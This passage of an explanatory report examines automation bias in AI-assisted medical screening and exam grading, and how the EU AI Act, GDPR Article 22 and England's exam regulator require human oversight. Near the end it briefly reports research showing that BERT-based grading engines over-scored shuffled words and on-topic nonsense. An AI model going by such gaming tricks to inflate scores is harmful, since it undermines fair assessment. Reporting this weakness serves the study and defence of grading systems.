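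Later studies mostly agree that AI errors mislead inexperienced readers more easily, but they disagree on whether experts are safe. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which even experts followed wrong advice, and clinicians did so after hearing that the system was unreliable.

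AI can also make people more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence in Mammography Interpretation by Radiology Residents*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing the AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had flagged something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

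### When readers get mostly difficult images

Removing easy images raises the share of the remaining ones that show disease. In the Scottish audit, 12% of all patients needed more than a routine recall, compared with 19% of those the program left for human graders. The graders' work would have become somewhat harder, but about four out of five of their patients would still have needed only routine recall.

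Sorting makes a much larger difference in breast screening. If 12% of mammograms get a score of 10 and include 87% of the cancers that screening finds, those mammograms contain about 46 such cancers per 1,000. The other 88% contain fewer than one per 1,000. These estimates are approximate because they combine Swedish and Norwegian figures.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* warns that radiologists who read a list with more cancers than usual may unconsciously shift their threshold for calling an image suspicious. A radiologist who finds cancer often may start to recall more healthy women, while one who reads only low scores may come to expect nothing and overlook the rare cancer. False alarms were equally common in both MASAI groups, so there was no large net shift. But false alarms could have risen among the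 high scores and fallen among the low ones without changing the overall rate.

The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Fleming and colleagues used images that people had already graded, so their audit couldn't measure fatigue, and the 44% saving in MASAI refers to workload, not tiredness. A shorter list should be less tiring, but a long run of difficult images may be more tiring. The UK National Screening Committee's review found four new studies of how automated eye grading affects patients, staff and programmes, but it wasn't clear whether their results would apply in the UK.

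Any loss of skill from lack of practice would take longer to appear, and neither programme really tests for it, because Scottish graders still see many healthy eyes and the MASAI radiologists read some of every kind of mammogram. The two experiments with wrong AI advice give indirect reason for concern. In both, the most experienced readers resisted the advice best, and they probably gained their skill on ordinary images as well as difficult ones. If software takes over the ordinary images, the next generation may have fewer chances to develop that resistance. Regular tests like Scotland's can detect a decline in skill, and returning some easy images to the graders' lists would give them practice.

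### What schools can and can't copy

Exam graders face the same change in their work. A teacher who sees only the answers a machine flagged as doubtful has no ordinary ones to compare them with, and may gradually become stricter or more lenient. Mixing in a random tenth of the answers the machine graded alone, without labeling them or showing their grades, would give the teacher a sense of the whole class and also provide a check on the machine's grading.

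Schools can also copy the design of MASAI, which randomly assigned women to one of two complete screening procedures and compared the results, rather than checking whether the AI agreed with a radiologist. The results therefore included any errors that people made because of the AI. A testing agency could randomly assign exams to its current procedure or a new one, then have experts grade a sample from both without knowing which was which.

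Letting software make only one kind of decision is harder to apply to exam grading. In eye screening, a large share of patients have no disease, and a single decision settles their cases. Exam answers are spread over a range of marks, so no comparable group exists. The closest equivalent is in Texas, where the only decision the program may make is to give blank or copied essays an automatic zero, the decision that can hurt a student most. These zeros cover about 10% of essays.

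A patient whom the Scottish program wrongly clears also has another chance to be diagnosed at the next screening. A student's essay normally isn't read again unless someone appeals, and a later exam tests different work, so the wrong grade stays on the record even if the student does well the next time.

Above all, no later diagnosis can show whether an essay was graded correctly. A tumour is there whether or not the radiologist sees it, but the mark an essay deserves depends on a scoring guide and the people who apply it. Later success at university or at work is a weak substitute because it also depends on money, health and teaching. The grade itself can also affect that success, since a student who wrongly fails may never get the university place where they could have shown the grade was wrong. The best available check is a panel of experts who grade independently, but the seven Scottish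 ophthalmologists show how much such a panel can disagree, even about a photograph of an eye.

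## Rules that require a human: Europe's AI and data laws and England's exam regulator

Scotland's eye-screening service lets software clear patients without a human looking at their images. An exam board would need more than accurate software to settle grades this way, because European law and England's exam regulator both restrict what software may decide alone.

Suppose an exam board has 10,000 scripts, each containing one student's answers to a whole paper. Its software grades 7,000 alone and sends 3,000 to examiners, who see the software's grade and can change it. The EU's AI Act would permit this arrangement. The EU's data protection law would permit it only under certain conditions, and England's exam regulator wouldn't permit it.

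### The EU AI Act: oversight of the system, not of every grade

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. The high-risk uses in education, listed in point 3 of Annex III, include deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating learning outcomes, and watching for cheating in tests. The Act's preamble says that such systems can determine the course of someone's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living. Badly designed ones can also perpetuate discrimination.

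Software that grades exams evaluates learning outcomes, so it is high-risk unless an exception applies. Article 6(3), which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces as amended in July 2026, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm and fits at least one of these descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting scanned pages.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already finished.
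- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and doesn't replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider must document why the exception applies, and the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. One example in the preamble of what it can cover is software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern.

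The board's software doesn't qualify for the exception, because its grade is final on 7,000 scripts. Having examiners review the other 3,000 doesn't help, because the law firm Freshfields reports that human involvement can't exempt a system from the high-risk class under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. A program that only decides whether an essay needs a second human reader, as e-rater originally did on the GRE, has a reasonable claim to the exception, but it would probably lose that claim if its score counted towards the student's score.

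Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override any result and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the board must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

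None of this requires a human to read every script. When software identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for grading, so the board's software could grade the 7,000 scripts alone.

The board would still need a way to notice malfunctions among those scripts, and the obvious way is to audit a random sample. A system that sends doubtful essays to humans but never samples the others, as Massachusetts seems to have done in 2025, would have trouble meeting this duty.

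Article 14's provision on automation bias requires only awareness, and an examiner who is aware of the bias can still accept a wrong grade from the software. Hiding the software's grade until the examiner has entered one would be a stronger safeguard, but Article 14 doesn't require it.

The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU adopted one in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For uses including education, the start moved to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the high-risk classification, Article 14 and the board's own duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

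### Article 22 of the GDPR: when a score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so the board can't wait until 2027 to comply. The GDPR covers exam scripts, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This very probably covers a grade that determines whether a student graduates, but very probably not a mark on a weekly quiz. Decisions that are covered are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented.

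The software alone decides the grade on 7,000 scripts, so the board needs one of these grounds. Consent is a weak one, because a student who has to take the exam can hardly refuse. A private language test might rely on its contract with the candidate, but it would have to show that automated grading was necessary and not just cheaper. A state exam would be safest relying on a law that authorises automated grading. If the board relies on consent or a contract, students also have the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the grade.

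Having an examiner confirm or change each grade may not make the 3,000 routed scripts safer, given the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan because of her score, and she asked the agency for the details behind it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

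The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise lose their protection, because the lender usually can't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to explain it.

By the same reasoning, an examiner who nearly always accepts the software's grade may not count as the one who decides it. The judgment sets no percentage, and a high acceptance rate doesn't prove deference, since examiners should accept nearly every grade if the software is nearly always right. The board can test for deference by having examiners grade some of the routed scripts blind, without seeing the software's grade. Suppose examiners who see the software's grade accept it on 98% of scripts, but blind graders give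 the same grade on only 60%. The software's accuracy can't explain that gap. Some examiners may have accepted a grade one mark from their own as a reasonable alternative, but even then the software's grade determined the result. If the blind graders instead matched the software on 97% of scripts, the 98% acceptance rate wouldn't be a concern.

The 60% agreement rate is realistic. In Texas, the engine's scores matched human scores about that often on low-confidence short answers worth two points. Scorers there grade without seeing the engine's score, which makes it much easier to show that a person made the decision.

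SCHUFA's score went to a separate company, whereas the board's examiners work for the board, and a court might treat that difference as important. But European data protection authorities had already taken a similar position on decisions within one organisation. In 2018 guidelines, they said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. The closest parallel to SCHUFA in education is probably a language test scored mostly by machine, if a university rejects everyone below a cut-off.

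The law is harder to apply when software routes single answers instead of whole scripts. If a paper has 20 answers and each has a 70% chance of staying with the software, about one student in 1,250 gets no human grading, so the board could argue that hardly any result is solely automated. Yet a student who fails by one point may have lost that point on an answer that no human read. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle whether a few human-graded answers are enough to make the whole result a human decision.

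### Ofqual: software can't be the only marker

Ofqual regulates school and vocational qualifications in England, including the GCSEs students take at 16 and the A levels they take at 18. Neither EU law governs exams there. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and Parliament voted in 2025 to loosen its rules on automated decisions. An English company that sold grading software in the EU would still have to follow the AI Act, which covers providers wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

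In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations (the exam boards and other bodies that issue qualifications) to say that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) states that "the use of AI as the sole mechanism for awarding marks does not ...". Ofqual updated its policy paper in July 2026, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of the deaf.

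The rule rests partly on Ofqual's definition of an assessor. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from an awarding organisation, quotes that definition as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which excludes software because it isn't a person.

The board's system therefore breaks England's rule against using AI as the sole marker, because 7,000 students had no human marker, even though examiners handle the other 3,000 scripts. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) also describes the rule as excluding AI as a "sole or primary marker", and software that grades 70% of scripts is the primary marker.

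It's less clear what would happen if examiners reviewed all 10,000 of the software's grades. The definition of an assessor includes people who review marking, but Williamson says it is an open question how much human involvement accountability requires. She also cites a legal argument, close to the SCHUFA reasoning, that software is still the decision-maker if a person approves its decisions without scrutinizing them.

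Ofqual (2024) distinguishes AI from computer-based marking in which human experts set the scoring rules in advance and the system can't go beyond them. The ban doesn't cover this kind of marking, which includes a program that checks one-word answers against an approved list.

Besides the requirement for human judgment, Ofqual also cites the risk of bias and inaccuracy and the difficulty of explaining how an AI arrived at a mark. Students in England can challenge a mark and have it reviewed, which is harder if nobody can say what the mark was based on. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this because, as Williamson points out, a language model's explanation may not reflect how it produced the grade.

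Routing is also hard to use for exams in England. Most answers are handwritten, and exam boards almost never try out questions beforehand or reuse them. Boards therefore have no graded answers for setting a new question's threshold until examiners have marked some during the short marking season.

Ofqual allows boards to use AI to check human marking and train examiners, and to run trials. Since late 2023, its innovation service has advised awarding organisations on whether an idea, including one they have already tried out, fits the rules before they introduce it widely. The service could support a design in which AI marks scripts in parallel with examiners and flags large differences. The table compares this design with the two above, assuming that one script in ten is flagged. The legal entries are probable readings, since no court has ruled on any of these designs.

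| Design | Human readings | AI Act, from December 2027 | GDPR Article 22 | Ofqual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software grades 7,000 alone, examiners review 3,000 | 3,000 | High-risk, lawful with oversight | Needs a legal ground for at least the 7,000 | Breaks the rules |
| Software grades all 10,000, examiners review every grade | 10,000 | High-risk, lawful with oversight | Depends on whether examiners really judge | Unsettled |
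| Examiners grade all 10,000 blind, software flags large differences for a second examiner | 11,000 | Probably exempt | Not solely automated | Complies |

The parallel design, which uses AI much as ETS used e-rater to check human scores, is the easiest to defend under all of these rules, but it saves no work.

### Is a student owed a human reader?

Some arguments for involving a human in marking every script don't depend on accuracy. Ofqual's chief regulator argued in Tes that students legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their exams using expert judgment. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) reports that students, when asked, tend to be "vehemently opposed" to letting academics use AI in marking.

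Williamson gives stronger reasons for this view. Exams like the GCSE test what students have learned from a course, and a mark does not measure a separate quantity like temperature. Examiners decide what good work in history or English is, drawing on their knowledge of the subject and of how students learn it. Software trained on their past marks would keep applying the standards of the year those marks came from. Students might also write differently if they knew that no reader would understand them.

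The public may also judge human and software errors differently. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton's observation that people tolerate random errors in exams more readily than bias. Getting a tired examiner is bad luck that could happen to anyone, but software that undervalues a certain style of writing affects every student who writes that way. Routing adds another difference in treatment, because only some students get a human judgment. Williamson warns that the two groups would in practice face slightly different criteria.

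But students get only limited human judgment now. Usually a single examiner, whom the student never meets, reads the script under time pressure, and nobody checks the mark unless the board samples it or the student asks for a review. The board is responsible for the result, and it could equally be responsible for a result from software. If students are owed a person's judgment, having an examiner confirm a grade already on the screen is a poor way to provide it. When the grade they were shown was too harsh, the Greek teachers corrected only about half of the error. The argument therefore supports having examiners mark every script without seeing the machine's grade, which would give up nearly all the savings.

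### When another human reading costs more than it corrects

The opposite view is that requiring a human can make grading worse. The e-Assessment Association, a professional body whose members include technology providers, argues in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that examiners get tired, apply standards inconsistently and drift over time. Exam boards use double marking and moderation for this reason. The association asks whether AI can make assessment more accurate and fairer, even if it isn't perfect. It describes one project in which AI agreed with moderated marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of responses and sent the doubtful ones to humans. It doesn't state how often two examiners would have agreed on the same responses.

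In the opening section's example, the machine made 280 errors on the 7,000 answers it kept. If those answers were scripts, and examiners who are right 92% of the time regraded them all and replaced the machine's grades with their own, the number of errors would double to 560. Examiners might do better than 92% on these easier scripts, but they would have to reach 96% to match the machine.

A human reading is more useful as a check. Suppose examiners grade the 7,000 scripts blind, their mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, and a senior examiner correctly settles every disagreement. At most about 22 errors then remain. This takes about 7,800 readings to remove about 258 errors, or 30 readings per error. The opening section treats a wrong grade as ten times as costly as a reading, which would justify at most 10 per error. Requiring a human to read every script therefore makes sense only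 if a wrong grade does at least 30 times as much harm as a reading costs, or if the reading has value of its own.

The calculation assumes that the machine grades better than the examiners, and whether it does depends on the subject. The Texas engine agreed with human scorers on short answers slightly more often than a second human did. Three leading models put fewer than half of university essays in the right degree class. Williamson concludes that there is no general case for AI marking and that each qualification needs its own evidence.

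High agreement may also not last once students know that software grades their work. Williamson cites research in which grading engines built on BERT gave undeservedly high scores to shuffled words and to on-topic nonsense in complex language. Few students write like that for a human examiner, so a comparison on ordinary scripts wouldn't reveal the weakness, but tutors and students would have a strong incentive to find it.

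Supporters of automation reply that critics hold software to a double standard, since nobody can inspect an examiner's reasoning either. That is true of each examiner, but boards train examiners together and monitor their marking to catch individual failings. They could build similar checks around software, such as random audits. But a software fault can affect every script the software grades, not just one examiner's share. If an audit finds a wrong mark that nobody can explain, the board has to decide whether to have humans re-mark all 7,000 scripts. It would need enough trained examiners to do so before results day, and Williamson warns that their number could fall if boards stopped hiring teachers to mark each summer.
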